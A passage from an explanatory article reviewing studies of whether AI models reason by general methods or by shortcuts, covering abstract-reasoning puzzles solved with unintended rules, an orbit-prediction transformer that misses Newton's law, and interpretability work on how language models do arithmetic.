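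Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the tasks. With three examples of each rule, it solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it solved all ten in 58% of tasks, more than any of the language models did. This suggests that the network often learned only part of a rule from three examples.

The same models averaged 54% on an older set of tasks, public since 2023, and 31% on the new set. Memorization of the older tasks could explain the difference, but the new tasks could also be harder. In the older counting tasks, for instance, the answer was usually a separate bar, while in the new ones it is drawn as stripes on top of the original grid.

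### Right answers from unintended rules

Another approach is to ask the model for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute. They gave 480 of the older puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

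In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received each colour as a number that the designers had assigned arbitrarily. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

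With text input and Python tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% people solved. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Excluding those answers would lower o3's score to about 55% and the human score to about 68%.

The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all those rules were unintended, the human score would fall to 54%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, so they had no number codes to exploit.

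Scores can also understate what a model has worked out. When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time but produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time, so it often found the rule but failed to draw the result.

The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of its method. The grid agreed with the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could produce the grid one way and describe another. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. Models therefore tended to give unintended rules in general, but a single attempt does not establish how a model solves a particular puzzle.

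### Whether a model of orbits learns Newton's law

Physics offers a clear case of accurate prediction by two different methods. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so he could predict a planet's position by extending the curve. Newton explained the curve with a force that also governs falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

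In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it further on a few examples of a related task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already represented masses and distances correctly should need few examples.

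The predicted forces were poor. The researchers then gave the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It returned five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

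This is good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It is weaker evidence that the model behaved as if it had a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues concluded. A program that fits formulas to inaccurate predictions partly fits the errors, which would differ between samples anyway.

They also ran a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so the difficulty was probably recognizing that it applied.

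A result from the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict accurately and still have gaps in what it has learned. Models trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When researchers trained one type of model to reproduce the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token training rewards a model only for distinctions that help it predict the next token.

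### How the design of a network changes its method

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

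For short time steps, two positions and the current acceleration are enough to calculate the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

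| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Test scores would therefore have favored the network that used Kepler's method over the one that used Newton's.

Their version of the problem was easier because every sun had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. Reading a quantity from a network also does not prove that the network uses it. Pushing the planet off course without marking the change in the input could test this. A network using the force should follow the new path almost immediately, while one fitting an ellipse to 100 positions should be wrong until most of the positions from before the push had left its input.

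### Arithmetic inside models

Interpretability researchers try to see a model's method directly by studying activity inside the network. Arithmetic is a convenient test because a model could recall stored answers, follow an algorithm such as column addition, or do something in between.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a method between recalling memorised answers and following a general algorithm. They studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The answers depended mostly on about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely as the next token. No single neuron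 was enough to pick out 158, but their combined effect favoured it.

Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that these neurons mattered by switching them off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". On the problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons were active but gave the correct answer slightly less support.

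Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in the same model, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While the model was adding 347 and 231, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, the replacement produced the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units and 33% for the tens. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24% and 15%. These groups therefore explain only part of what the models do. The main experiments also left out sums that required carrying.

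Both descriptions can be right. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 8 is a heuristic in one study and part of the units group in the other. Each team looked for patterns it had defined in advance, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that such human categories may not match those the network uses. Both teams also studied models that answer in one step, whereas a reasoning model can write out column addition in its chain of thought.

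Mondorf and colleagues looked inside Qwen3.5-27B for signs of more abstract methods. In its middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when their rules and layouts differed. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, compared with 50% by chance. The figure barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The general-method account predicts such shared representations, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses them to find its answers.

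Vafa and colleagues tested the behaviour of their model of orbits instead of examining its internal mechanisms. They note that these mechanisms are hard to understand in large models, and that even a good account of them may not show how a model behaves on new data.

### Whether a collection of heuristics can be general

Simple rules can combine into an exact method, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with an algorithm that would work for any numbers. Baeumel and colleagues summarize an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two pathways for addition, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. If the estimate is "570 to 579" and the last digit is 8, the answer must be 578, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 8. A table for working out the last digit needs only 100 entries, whereas a table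 for adding any two three-digit numbers would need 810,000.

The heuristics could be fully reliable on short numbers and useless on long ones, because the estimate has to fall within the right range of ten numbers however large the sum is. That allows an error of around 2% for a sum of about 500, but only one part in 50 million for a sum of about 500 million. Column addition doesn't need this increasing precision, since each step uses only two digits and a carry.

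The general-method account does not require a single algorithm, since a large enough collection of heuristics might also work on new kinds of problem. Block makes a similar point with his Martians, whom he counts as intelligent however their minds work. Roitblat could answer that if the collection is fixed in training, a problem will eventually arise that none of the heuristics fit. Listing the model's existing heuristics would not show whether it could create a new representation for such a problem.

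Even partial knowledge of a model's method can make tests more informative, because different methods produce different errors. A model that adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit should often get the last digit of a long sum right and the middle digits wrong. A model that recalls similar sums would not be especially likely to make that mistake. If researchers predicted this pattern and then found it, the wrong answers would be evidence of how the model adds.
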